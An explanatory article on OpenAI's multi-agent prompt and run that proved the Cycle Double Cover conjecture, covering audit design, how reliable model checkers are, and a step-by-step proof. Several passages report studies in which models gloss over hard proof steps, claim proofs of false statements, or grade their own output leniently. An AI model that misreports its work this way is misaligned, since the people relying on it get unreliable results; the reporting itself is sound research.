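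Recording failures is also useful because one failure can rule out many candidates. Zheng and colleagues distinguish searches by how much one agent's result tells the others. When people guess a password, a wrong guess rules out nothing else, so more guessers help, but communication only prevents repeats. If each step reveals the next, extra searchers don't help. But if candidates share components, showing that one component is wrong rules out every candidate that contains it. A proof search is partly like this, because a counterexample to a lemma rules out every route that relies on it. This suggests that agents should share refutations early, even while the root agent withholds which approach it favors. In the experiments, agents that could choose what to report often left out their results, especially negative ones, and groups that reported less needed more communication links to limit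 wrong hypotheses.

Finally, the prompt tells the root to keep "several incompatible proof routes alive through multiple rounds". It doesn't define "incompatible", but an example might be an induction that shrinks the graph one edge at a time and an algebraic argument that labels the whole graph at once. A partial result from one is of little use to the other, so a flaw in one is unlikely to invalidate both. The digit-recognition experiment gives a reason to keep a weaker route going. One agent's 1,993-byte design had fallen behind the team's best, which was 1,970 bytes, but the agent combined it with part of another agent's design, and this led to the final 1,957-byte program.

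### The same rules on other problems

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, adapted the conjecture prompt to scientific research. They kept the instructions to try diverse approaches, withhold the favoured hypothesis early on, maintain a registry and redirect agents that converge. To test systems, they took the main questions of three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the answers, turned off web access, and counted how many of each paper's ten to twelve main findings a system rediscovered. Codex, running GPT-5.5 with the adapted prompt, recovered 15.4% of the findings on average.

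Du and Chung's own system, Station, recovered 62.7%. It has no root agent. Six agents, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, choose their own research directions, and a supervisor agent holds them to their choice for a minimum period. On one task, about how a game-playing program plans ahead, Codex recovered only 6.1%. Du and Chung concluded from the research records that the systems they compared with Station had chosen unsuitable things to measure early on, which spoiled the later work. The prompt's rules are supposed to prevent early commitment to a bad idea, but they don't seem to have been enough on their own.

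It's hard to tell which part of Station made the difference. Du and Chung don't credit decentralisation, because the systems also differed in their models and how they organised the work. Station used more tokens by the end of its runs, but it had already recovered 61.2% a third of the way through, when its token use was closer to Codex's. Removing both the supervisor and the periodic prompts to reflect on the work lowered Station's score on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%. So making agents stick with a direction probably helps, which is some evidence against moving them around too readily, but most of the gap must have another cause. The mixture of models is a plausible one, since models from different companies are less likely to share blind spots. If every agent in the conjecture run used the same model, as in OpenAI's API, no prompt could have added such a mixture.

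The test also differed from a proof search because a system had to make many separate findings to score well, and it had no exact way to check whether it was on the right track. For the conjecture, only one of the 64 agents had to find a proof.

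## Combining, checking and deciding when to stop

Only one agent had to find a proof, but the root agent had to tell it apart from flawed attempts. Dozens of agents working on a hard problem can easily produce dozens of arguments that look finished, most of which will contain a mistake. OpenAI's prompt has rules for what subagents may report, how other agents should look for errors in a candidate proof, and when the root agent may return an answer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many candidate proofs the run produced or what errors the checking agents found.

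### What the subagents report

OpenAI told the root to reject status reports and "vague optimism" from subagents and accept only concrete results: lemmas, constructions, equations, or counterexamples to another agent's proposed lemmas. For example, if a subagent proves that a smallest counterexample has no vertex with exactly two edges, an auditor can check the proof and every other subagent can use the result. No agent can check or build on a report that an induction is going well and the remaining cases should be similar.

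The prompt singles out one excuse, the claim that an "unproved global compatibility statement" is routine. Many approaches to this conjecture involve making a choice at every vertex and then showing that the choices agree along every edge. For example, suppose an agent tries to colour the edges of a cubic graph with three colours so that the three edges at each vertex are all different. This is easy at any one vertex, but each edge joins two vertices, and the choices at both must give it the same colour. In the Petersen graph, that is impossible. An agent that explained how to colour the edges at one vertex and called the rest routine would have skipped the difficult part. The published proof also needs choices to agree along every edge, and much of it is devoted to showing that they can.

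Models tend to skip the hard part of a proof. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. In its second round, in June 2026, 30 expert referees graded 39 solutions from four systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and glossed over the most difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that models also make crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, where readers easily miss them.

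### Combining the results

Once the subagents have developed their ideas enough to share, the root has to combine them. OpenAI told it to "repeatedly synthesize, challenge, redirect, and launch new rounds".

As an invented example, suppose one subagent proves that it is enough to consider bridgeless cubic graphs, and another proves the conjecture for cubic graphs that stay connected when any two edges are removed. Both results are correct, but they don't cover bridgeless cubic graphs that can be disconnected by removing two edges. The root might miss this gap and mistake the two results for a complete proof. If it notices the gap, it can start a new round and ask a third subagent about these graphs.

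An auditor that saw only one of the two lemmas would find nothing wrong with it, because the gap is in how they are combined. So even if each lemma is checked as it arrives, some agent still has to check the assembled proof, including whether it meets the conditions of each lemma.

The prompt allows for the possibility that the first wave of attempts fails. The run took just under an hour, long enough for several ten-minute rounds, but the successful idea could have come from the first.

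### Seven errors to look for

An adversarial agent's task is to find errors in a candidate proof. OpenAI listed seven errors for these agents to look for in every candidate, and small graphs show how each could go unnoticed.

The first is covering an edge the wrong number of times. Suppose a graph has four vertices, A, B, C and D, with an edge between every pair. It has six edges, and its four triangles form a cycle double cover. A list containing triangle ABC twice, ABD once and ACD once has the same total length, 12, but AB and AC occur three times while BD and CD occur only once. Proving only that edges occur twice on average would not rule out this list.

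The next error is to count a closed walk as a cycle when it uses the same edge twice. (A closed walk that repeats vertices but no edges is harmless, because it splits into cycles.) In a graph made of two triangles joined by a bridge, a walk can go round the first triangle, cross the bridge, go round the second triangle and come back over the bridge. It uses the bridge twice and every other edge once. With one extra copy of each triangle, every edge is covered exactly twice, although a graph with a bridge can't have a cycle double cover. Auditors can therefore quickly reject any candidate proof that never uses the assumption that the graph is bridgeless, because it would also apply to this graph.

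Parallel edges can cause errors because two of them form a cycle of length two. If three parallel edges join two vertices, each pair of edges is a cycle, and the three pairs together form a double cover. If an argument assumes that every cycle has at least three edges, it implies that this graph has no cycles. A reduction can create parallel edges even in a graph that starts without them. If an agent contracts one edge of a triangle, merging that edge's two ends into one vertex, the other two edges become parallel.

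Disconnected graphs are easy to cover, since each piece can have its own cycles. But a proof may rely on a tool that works only for connected graphs, such as a spanning tree, which is a set of edges that links all the vertices without forming a cycle. An agent could also wrongly define a bridge as an edge whose removal leaves the graph disconnected. Every edge in a pair of separate triangles would then be a bridge, and the theorem would not apply to that graph. OpenAI avoids this by defining a bridge as an edge whose removal increases the number of pieces.

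A cutvertex is a vertex whose removal splits a connected part of the graph, like the centre of the bowtie. Some useful facts fail in graphs with a cutvertex. For example, if a graph stays connected after losing any single vertex, any two of its edges lie on a common cycle, but no cycle in the bowtie contains edges from both triangles. A proof that uses this fact has to split the graph at its cutvertices first.

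The sixth error is a reduction that creates a bridge. An induction assumes that a smaller bridgeless graph has a cover and uses it to build one for the original graph. If the original graph is a triangle, deleting one edge makes the other two bridges, so the smaller graph has no cover. Contracting an edge is safe, as Oum notes, because any division of the contracted graph into two sides also divides the original, with the same edges crossing between the sides.

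Another common reduction sometimes creates a bridge. It takes two edges that meet at a vertex V, say VA and VB, and replaces them with a single edge AB. Suppose the graph has edges VA, VB, AB and AC, and two parallel edges between V and C. After the replacement, two edges join A to B, but only AC connects them to the rest of the graph, so AC is a bridge. Replacing VB and one of the VC edges with a new edge BC creates no bridge. A proof that chooses a replacement without checking for bridges therefore has a gap. Oum's exposition uses a lemma by Herbert Fleischner, which guarantees under certain conditions that at least one of two such replacements creates no bridge.

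The last error is circular reasoning. Suppose we number the cycles in a double cover and write on each edge the numbers of the two cycles that contain it. Each number then appears on an even number of edges at every vertex. Conversely, any labelling that has this property and puts two different numbers on each edge gives a double cover, because the edges with each number split into cycles. The claim that every bridgeless graph has such a labelling is therefore equivalent to the conjecture, and an agent that cites it as a known fact is assuming what it has to prove. But auditors can't reject a proof just because it contains an equivalent statement. The published proof also uses such a labelling, but it isn't circular because it constructs the labelling.

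The list is so specific that it may come from earlier false proofs. In an online discussion of the prompt, someone replying to a reader called mNovak made the same guess about details such as the two-edge cycles and disconnected graphs. If that is right, OpenAI had tried this conjecture before. But a graph theorist could have written the same list without seeing any failed attempts, because these are well-known traps.

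### What repeated checking is worth

Suppose that 2% of candidate proofs are correct, and that an auditor passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are correct, and 190 of those pass. Of the 9,800 wrong candidates, 980 pass. A candidate that passes one audit is therefore correct with probability 190/1,170, or about 0.16. Most of the candidates that pass are wrong, even though the auditor is usually right, because wrong candidates far outnumber correct ones.

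If a second auditor makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 181 correct and 98 wrong candidates survive both audits, and the probability that a surviving candidate is correct rises to 0.65. A third independent audit leaves about 171 correct and 10 wrong, which raises the probability to 0.95. Each audit a proof passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

Auditors that are copies of one model probably don't make independent mistakes. If the model has learned a false version of a theorem, every copy may accept a proof that uses it. In the conjecture run, the same model probably also wrote the candidate proofs, so whatever led it to write a bad step could also lead it to accept that step in an audit. A new subagent at least hasn't read the reasoning that led to the mistake, but it has the same training.

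Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken voting by models. Nine models from seven families judged pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and 64 judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.5. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time. Judging sentences is different from checking proofs, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, but the errors of copies of one model should be at least as correlated as those of models from different companies.

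*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation. Taking the majority verdict of five checks instead of one improved accuracy by 11 percentage points when errors were independent, but by only 5 points when they had a common cause in the prompt. When 90% of the errors coincided, the majority verdict was slightly less accurate than a single check.

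The audits in the conjecture run differ somewhat from voting, though, because if one auditor finds a real error, the proof is wrong even if the other 63 pass it. Their reliability depends on how often every auditor misses the same error. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this by dividing errors into those that all similar auditors miss and those that each auditor misses independently. More audits help catch only the second kind.

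The table applies this model to the example. Each auditor still passes 10% of wrong proofs, but in the last two columns every auditor passes some of the same wrong proofs.

| Audits passed | Probability correct if no misses are shared | If a tenth are shared | If half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 5 | More than 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

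In the third column, where only one wrong proof in a hundred fools every auditor, three audits give 0.62 instead of 0.95. More audits eventually lower this figure slightly, because each one rejects a few correct proofs while the wrong proofs that fool every auditor keep passing.

### How well models check proofs

The auditor in the example may be more accurate than a real one. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested checkers on 21 proofs from First Proof problems, 11 of which experts had found valid and 10 invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. If an auditor passes 20% of wrong proofs, as this model did, instead of 10%, three independent audits raise the probability in the example to only 0.69. The two invalid proofs that the model passed stated false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking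 form, on topics where the model was weak, so other copies of the same model would probably pass them too.

Results on competition problems are similar. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best had a balanced accuracy of 87.7%, the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of wrong proofs it rejected. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and asked 20 models to grade the solutions from 0 to 7. No model agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

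Newer models still have this problem. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared three smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI with expert reviewers on proofs for the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of research-level problems in number theory. The models and the experts classified each proof as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and they agreed 66% of the time. People also make mistakes. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that in February 2026 the company initially believed its model's proof of one First Proof problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians commented.

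Making auditors stricter, as the prompt does by calling them adversarial, catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. Sun's stricter checker had to expand every step of a proof and trace each fact to its source. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to accept three of the 11 valid ones. In one case, it didn't assume a property that specialists take for granted. Sorani and colleagues gave their models extra summaries and lists of possible problems, which cut wrongly approved proofs from 7.1% of all verdicts to 4.9%. But the models rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement with the experts didn't improve.

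Requiring a proof to pass a strict check many times makes rejecting a correct proof more likely. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that has the same model check each olympiad proof 64 times, and accepts the proof only if at least 60 checks return a verdict and every verdict is favourable. If the checks were independent and each passed 95% of correct proofs, only about 5% of correct proofs would pass 60 checks. This rule makes sense only if the checks almost always pass correct proofs, or if they tend to reject the same ones.

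In a search like the conjecture run, the best protection against false alarms is to make auditors point to a specific error. The root can then examine the error, ask the author to fix it or give the dispute to another agent. If auditors returned only a verdict, the root would have to choose between ignoring objections and throwing away good proofs. The prompt requires concrete results, which should help, but it doesn't specify how many audits a proof needs or how to settle disagreements.

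It also seems to help if auditors look for different things. Naik and colleagues used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write prompts that would help a small open model find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model caught 108 of the flawed proofs with the strictest single prompt and 137 with a set of 12 prompts. Claude Code had refined the prompts on these same proofs, so they might work less well on new ones. Some of the prompts, used alone, led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. The root could use OpenAI's list of seven errors in a similar way by giving each auditor one or two to look for. OpenAI's prompt requires checks for all seven but lets the root decide how to divide them.

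Naik and colleagues noticed that models often fill a gap in a proof with their own argument and then approve the proof, without realising that the author never made that argument. One of the 12 prompts uses this tendency by asking the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if the repair isn't trivial. An auditor in the conjecture run could easily make the same mistake, for instance by supplying the missing case in the two-lemma example.

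Some direct evidence suggests that models are worse at checking their own work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model that misgraded 28.9% of o3's own proofs, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of two other sets of proofs. It also tended to treat fatal gaps as minor omissions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), GPT-5.2 looked for illegitimate shortcuts in solutions to science problems and flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of those by other models. GPT-5.2 may have been lenient with its own solutions, or they may have been better, since auditors from two other companies flagged only 21.6% of them. In the same experiment, an auditor accepted a solution that included a supposed check that a number was prime, although the number is 23² × 1867. An auditor that could run a short program would have caught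 this error.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on Sol. It tested Sol on 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers. Sol produced 82 proposed proofs and counterexamples, and the stronger Sol Pro then attempted the remaining conjectures. New instances of the same models checked the candidates and passed 80 to 85% of them. But no experts checked the results, so we don't know whether the new instances rejected the right ones. We can't learn this from the Cycle Double Cover run either, because its proof has held up since publication and even a careless auditor can pass a correct proof.

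### When the root may return

OpenAI told the root to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists". The Decoder points out that this rules out the most likely honest answer, that the conjecture is open. *Eureka* (2026), a system that writes proofs in Lean, also tells its agent that the statement is provable and that it should keep going until a proof passes verification. This is safer in Lean because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. OpenAI has published no evidence that the conjecture run had a similar check, so other agents may have been the only protection against a false proof.

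If the conjecture had been false, the instruction could have pushed the agents towards a convincing but wrong proof. A benchmark called BrokenArXiv measures this risk by asking models to prove false claims based on recent research. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that models regularly claimed to have proved such statements when the benchmark first appeared in March. In the August edition, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than Sol, never did so in 168 responses. It identified the claim as false in 77 of them and admitted that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. The conjecture prompt puts more pressure on the model than the benchmark does, because it tells the model that a proof exists and doesn't allow either of those answers. It's unclear whether the root could even have reported a genuine counterexample. One line of the prompt rejects counterexamples only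 if they lack a full proof that no cover exists, but a later line allows the root to return only with an affirmative proof.

The prompt also rules out partial results, such as proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. Decades of work had produced many results like these, and a model could easily have returned a polished new one instead of continuing.

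The instructions contradict each other about what to do if the search fails. In one place, the root should report "the strongest rigorously proved derivation and its exact remaining gap". A few lines later, it may not return a reduction, a partial result or an isolated missing lemma, and should keep launching new rounds. A root that followed the later instruction would work until it found a proof, hit a software limit or was stopped by a person. If it found no proof, it would never report what it had learned. The contradiction didn't matter in the published run because the root had a proof to return.

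Forbidding every answer except a complete proof also carries a risk, because the easiest way for an agent to finish is then to present a bad proof. OpenAI partly guards against this by requiring the proof to survive an adversarial audit first. In June, First Proof gave GPT-5.5 Pro a simpler prompt, supplied by OpenAI, that told the model to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved" but didn't mention an audit. The model still returned a solution to a geometry problem on which, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, no system made substantial progress.

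A system can avoid this by declining to answer. In First Proof's third round, in October, wrong answers could score below zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three right. GPT-6 Astra got seven right. Declining saves mathematicians from reading bad proofs, but it would have been useless to OpenAI here, since the company wanted only a proof.

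The root was also supposed to spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of returning or giving up", but it returned in just under one hour. Taken literally, the instruction applies even after the root has a complete proof, so the root broke it. A more sensible reading is that the eight hours apply only if the search is failing, and that the root can return once a proof has passed its audit. Either way, the instruction may have been useful as a sign of how much effort OpenAI expected.

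The last paragraph of the prompt restricts web searches. The agents could look up ordinary background and named theorems, but could not search for a solution to the conjecture or check whether it was open. They also could not give "the conjecture is open" as their answer. These rules stop an agent from copying a solution, and from concluding that the problem is hopeless because so many people have failed.

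Restricting web search may also have saved effort. When Jenne and colleagues first gave Sol their conjectures, they let it search the web, and it made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture. Some of its answers seemed to be more about the literature than the problem, and asking for precise citations probably made this worse. They turned search off for later attempts. A complete ban would have had a drawback, though, because the published proof depends on known theorems whose exact conditions matter.

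Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to make the model work as hard as the problem requires. This fits other mathematicians' accounts to the magazine of models that try to avoid a hard problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it. Only about a third of the prompt directly pushes the model to keep going or stops it from giving up. The rest defines the problem, organises the search and describes the checks. But his description is fair if it includes the demands for varied approaches and new rounds, since a model that stops after one idea is also avoiding effort.

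## The proof, step by step

The proof starts from an edge labelling, known since the 1970s, that gives each edge one of eight vectors. It then replaces each edge's vector with a pair of vectors, chosen so that the edges whose pairs contain any particular vector form separate cycles. Every edge has two vectors in its pair, so it lies on exactly two of the cycles. Suitable pairs are easy to find at a single vertex, but it is hard to make the choices at different vertices agree. OpenAI's paper writes this condition as a system of linear equations and proves that the system always has a solution.

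Each vector consists of three bits, so there are eight vectors, from 000 to 111. Mathematicians write this set as F₂³. Vectors add bit by bit modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 110 + 011 = 101. Adding any vector to itself gives 000, so adding and subtracting are the same operation, and if p + q = r, then p = q + r.

An even subgraph is a set of edges with an even number of them meeting at every vertex. Any such set splits into cycles, by the walk argument from the `even_sets` example.

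### Reducing the problem to cubic graphs

It's enough to prove the conjecture for cubic graphs without loops. OpenAI cites Jaeger's survey for this, and *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (Kintali, 2026) gives a full construction. It starts with any bridgeless graph, sets the loops aside, and replaces each vertex with a ring that has one new vertex for every edge that met the old one. Each of those edges is attached to its own vertex of the ring. If the old vertex had only two edges, the ring is a pair of parallel edges. (No vertex had just one edge, because that edge would be a bridge.) Every new vertex meets two ring edges and one original edge, so the new graph is cubic.

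The new graph has no bridges either, because every edge lies on a cycle. For a ring edge, that cycle is the ring itself. Each original edge lay on a cycle of the original graph, and we can turn that cycle into a cycle of the new graph by going part of the way round each ring it reaches.

Suppose that the new graph has a cycle double cover, and shrink every ring back to a single vertex. A cycle that never left its ring shrinks to a point, and we discard it. Any other cycle becomes a closed walk that uses no edge twice. If the walk passes through a vertex more than once, it splits into cycles. In the bowtie, for example, the central vertex becomes a ring of four, and one cycle in the new graph can go round both triangles, crossing the ring twice. That cycle shrinks to a figure of eight, which splits into the two triangles.

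Shrinking never adds or removes an original edge, so the cycles still cover each one exactly twice. Finally, we put back the loops and use each one twice as its own cycle.

### A flow with no zeros

In this proof, a flow assigns each edge a three-bit vector so that the vectors at each vertex add up to 000. The flow is nowhere-zero if no edge gets 000. Flows generally need a direction on each edge, but these don't, because each three-bit vector is its own negative.

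A graph with a bridge has no nowhere-zero flow. The vectors at each vertex of a flow sum to 000, so the total over all the vertices on one side of the bridge is also 000. Each edge within that side is counted twice in this total, once at each end, and cancels out. Only the bridge's vector remains, so it must be 000.

P. A. Kilpatrick, in a master's thesis of 1975, and François Jaeger independently proved that a bridge is the only obstacle, so every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero flow of this kind. Oum gives a short proof for graphs that stay connected after losing any two edges:

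1. Double every edge. The doubled graph stays connected after losing any five edges, and a theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams then guarantees that it contains three spanning trees with no edge in common.
2. Return to the original graph. Two of the trees may now share an edge, but no edge lies in all three, because each edge had only two copies.
3. Use each tree to set one bit of every edge's vector. An edge outside the tree forms a cycle with the path through the tree that joins its ends. Set the bit to 1 on edges that lie on an odd number of these cycles, and to 0 on the rest.

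The edges with a 1 in a given position form an even subgraph, so the bits in that position add up to 0 modulo 2 at each vertex. An edge outside a tree lies on just one of that tree's cycles, so its bit for that tree is 1. Every edge lies outside at least one of the three trees, so no edge gets 000.

If removing two edges would disconnect the graph, we merge the ends of one of them, find a flow on the smaller graph, and give the merged edge the same vector as the other edge. If the graph is already disconnected, we find a flow for each piece separately.

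Other versions of the proof start from a later and stronger theorem by Paul Seymour, which guarantees a flow whose values are nonzero whole numbers from −5 to 5. A theorem by Tutte then converts this into a three-bit flow. Kintali takes this route, as does Carmesin's outline, but OpenAI points out that the older result is enough.

In a cubic graph, the three flow values at a vertex are all different. If two were equal, they would add up to 000, so the third would have to be 000. The values therefore have the form x, y and x + y.

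Two bits would not be enough. There are only three nonzero two-bit vectors, 01, 10 and 11, so a nowhere-zero flow would have to use each of them once at every vertex. That would be a three-colouring of the edges, which the Petersen graph doesn't have.

Each of the flow's three bits picks out an even subgraph, but these subgraphs don't yet form a double cover because together they may cover an edge once, twice or three times. Combining them in all seven possible ways gives even subgraphs that together cover every edge exactly four times, as mathematicians showed in 1983, but the conjecture requires each edge to be covered exactly twice.

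### From pairs of vectors to cycles

The graph has a cycle double cover if we can give every edge a pair of different vectors so that, at each vertex, each of the eight vectors appears in the pairs of two edges or none. To see why, take all the edges whose pairs contain a given vector s. Every vertex meets two of these edges or none, so they form separate cycles. If we do this for all eight vectors, every edge lies on exactly two of the cycles, one for each vector in its pair.

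This generalises the old argument for three-colourable graphs. Let p and q be two different nonzero vectors, and let 0 be the vector 000. Every red edge gets the pair {0, p}, every blue edge {0, q} and every green edge {p, q}. For each of 0, p and q, the edges whose pairs contain that vector form one of the three two-coloured sets of cycles from that argument. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, treats the eight vectors as colours and calls an assignment of suitable pairs an "edge-bicolouring". With more than three vectors available, the pairs can vary across the graph, which gives enough freedom to deal with graphs that have no three-colouring.

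### Building the pairs at one vertex

Number the three edges at a vertex 1, 2 and 3, in any order. Let their flow values be x, y and z, where z = x + y. Kintali pictures the vectors 0, x and z as the corners of a triangle and gives each edge one of its sides:

| Edge | Flow value | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | {0, x} |
| 2 | y | {x, z} |
| 3 | z | {0, z} |

Each corner of a triangle lies on two sides, so 0, x and z each appear in two pairs, and the other five vectors appear in none. This is the condition we need at a vertex. The two vectors in each pair also add up to the edge's flow value. For edge 2, for example, x + z = y.

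We can add the same vector t to all three corners, which gives the pairs {t, t + x}, {t + x, t + z} and {t, t + z}. These pairs still form a triangle, and each keeps its sum because the two copies of t cancel. So every vertex has eight possible shifts, all of which work locally.

Oum avoids numbering the edges by giving each edge the flow values of the other two, so the pairs are {y, z}, {x, z} and {x, y}. These pairs form the same triangle, shifted by y.

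But an edge has two ends, and the triangle at each end assigns it a pair. Both pairs have the same sum, the edge's flow value. The eight vectors split into four pairs with that sum, so if we chose the shifts at random, the two pairs on an edge would match a quarter of the time. For the proof to work, they must match on every edge.

### Making the two ends agree

To turn this into equations, define the offset g(v, e) of an edge e at a vertex v. It is x, the flow value of edge 1, if e is edge 2 at v, and 0 otherwise. Write t(v) for the shift at v and f(e) for the flow value of e. The pair that v assigns to e is then

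> {t(v) + g(v, e), t(v) + g(v, e) + f(e)}

Two pairs {A, A + p} and {B, B + p} are the same exactly when A + B is 0 or p. In the first case A = B, and in the second the same two vectors appear in the opposite order. So for an edge e that joins u and v, the pairs at its two ends agree exactly when t(u) + t(v) + g(u, e) + g(v, e) is 0 or f(e).

Let d(e) = g(u, e) + g(v, e) be the mismatch between the two offsets, and let ε(e) be a bit that records which of the two cases holds. The condition becomes

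> t(u) + t(v) + ε(e)f(e) = d(e)

Each edge gives one such equation. We know the flow values and the mismatches, and must find the shifts and the bits ε. Each vector equation is three equations between bits, one for each position.

A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges. The shifts contain 3n unknown bits and the ε add another 3n/2, for a total of 9n/2 unknowns. Each edge gives three equations between bits, so there are also 9n/2 equations. Adding the same vector to every shift doesn't change t(u) + t(v), so any solution comes with at least seven others. When a system has as many equations as unknowns and its solutions are not unique, some right-hand sides have no solution. The proof therefore has to show that the mismatches never produce such a right-hand side.

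### A worked example

Take a graph with two vertices, u and v, and three parallel edges a, b and c between them. Let the flow values be x on a, y on b and x + y on c, where x and y are different and nonzero. Number the edges in the order a, b, c at u and in the order b, a, c at v. If both shifts are 0, the ends assign these pairs:

| Edge | Flow value | Pair at u | Pair at v | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
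| a | x | {0, x} | {y, x + y} | y |
| b | y | {x, x + y} | {0, y} | x |
| c | x + y | {0, x + y} | {0, x + y} | 0 |

Only edge c has the same pair at both ends. The equations for the shifts are

> t(u) + t(v) + ε(a)x = y
>
> t(u) + t(v) + ε(b)y = x
>
> t(u) + t(v) + ε(c)(x + y) = 0

Edge a allows t(u) + t(v) to be y or x + y, edge b allows x or x + y, and edge c allows 0 or x + y. The only value that satisfies all three is x + y, with every ε equal to 1. So we can take t(u) = 0 and t(v) = x + y.

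Now both ends assign {0, x} to a, {x, x + y} to b and {0, x + y} to c. The vector 0 appears on edges a and c, x on a and b, and x + y on b and c. Each pair of edges forms a cycle of length two, and together the three cycles cover every edge exactly twice. The other seven solutions come from adding the same vector to both shifts, which changes the vector corresponding to each cycle but not the cycles themselves.

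If we had numbered the edges a, b, c at both vertices, all the mismatches would have been 0, and we could have left every shift at 0. We can arrange this for any cubic graph whose edges can be three-coloured, by giving each colour its own flow value and numbering the edges at every vertex in the same order of colours. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (Hušek and Šámal, 2026) traces this special case to Tutte's work in 1949 and identifies the key novelty of OpenAI's proof as allowing nonzero right-hand sides.

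### Why the system always has a solution

The equations p + q = 0 and p + q = 1 can't both hold, and adding them modulo 2 gives 0 = 1. In every unsolvable system of linear equations modulo 2, some of the equations add up to 0 = 1. This is because elimination only adds and reorders equations, and it ends in either a solution or 0 = 1. OpenAI's paper expresses the same fact through dual vector spaces, but Geelen and Kintali use the elementary version.

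So it is enough to prove that whenever all the unknowns cancel in a sum of some of the equations, the right-hand sides of those equations add up to 0.

Suppose we have such a collection of equations. For each edge e, we record which of its three bit equations are in the collection in a three-bit vector r(e), which Kintali calls a tester. For example, the tester 101 means that the collection contains the equations for the first and third bits. To add up the chosen bits of a vector s, we take the dot product r(e)·s. We multiply the two vectors bit by bit and add the results, so 101·110 = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

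The unknowns cancel only if the testers meet two conditions:

- The bit ε(e) appears only in the equation for e, where it ends up multiplied by r(e)·f(e). So r(e)·f(e) = 0 for every edge.
- The shift t(v) appears in the equations for the three edges at v. So the testers of those edges add up to 000.

The right-hand sides add up to the sum of r(e)·d(e) over all the edges. Each mismatch d(e) is the sum of the offsets at the edge's two ends, so we can work out the total vertex by vertex. At any vertex, only edge 2 can have a nonzero offset, and that offset is x. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the testers of the three edges there, the vertex contributes r₂·x.

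The main step is to show that this contribution is 1 when an odd number of the three testers are nonzero, and 0 when an even number are. By the two conditions, r₁·x = 0, r₂·y = 0, r₃·z = 0 and r₃ = r₁ + r₂. Taking the dot product of the last equation with x gives r₃·x = r₂·x, and taking it with y gives r₃·y = r₁·y. Since z = x + y and r₃·z = 0, we also have r₃·x = r₃·y. Therefore r₂·x, r₃·x, r₃·y and r₁·y are all equal.

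If they equal 1, none of the testers can be 000, so three testers are nonzero, which is an odd number.

If they equal 0, every tester has dot product 0 with both x and y. Only two of the eight vectors have this property. One is 000, and we call the other w. For example, if x = 100 and y = 010, then w = 001. Each tester is therefore 000 or w. The three add up to 000, so w must occur twice or not at all, and an even number of testers are nonzero.

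We now add up the contributions from all the vertices. The total has the same parity as the number of nonzero testers, counted at every vertex. Every edge has two ends, so this count includes each nonzero tester twice and is even. The right-hand sides add up to 0, so the contradiction 0 = 1 never appears and the system has a solution. This completes the proof.

The worked example, with x = 100 and y = 010, shows the cancellation. The testers 010 on a, 100 on b and 110 on c meet both conditions. The mismatches are 010, 100 and 000, so the right-hand sides contribute 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 0. If exactly one of the first two mismatches had been 000, the equations would have had no solution.

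The argument depends on the vectors having exactly three bits. With four bits, four vectors instead of two have dot product 0 with both x and y, and three nonzero ones can add up to 0000. For example, if x = 1000 and y = 0100, the testers at a vertex could be 0010, 0001 and 0011, which add up to 0000. The vertex then contributes 0, so the parity count fails.

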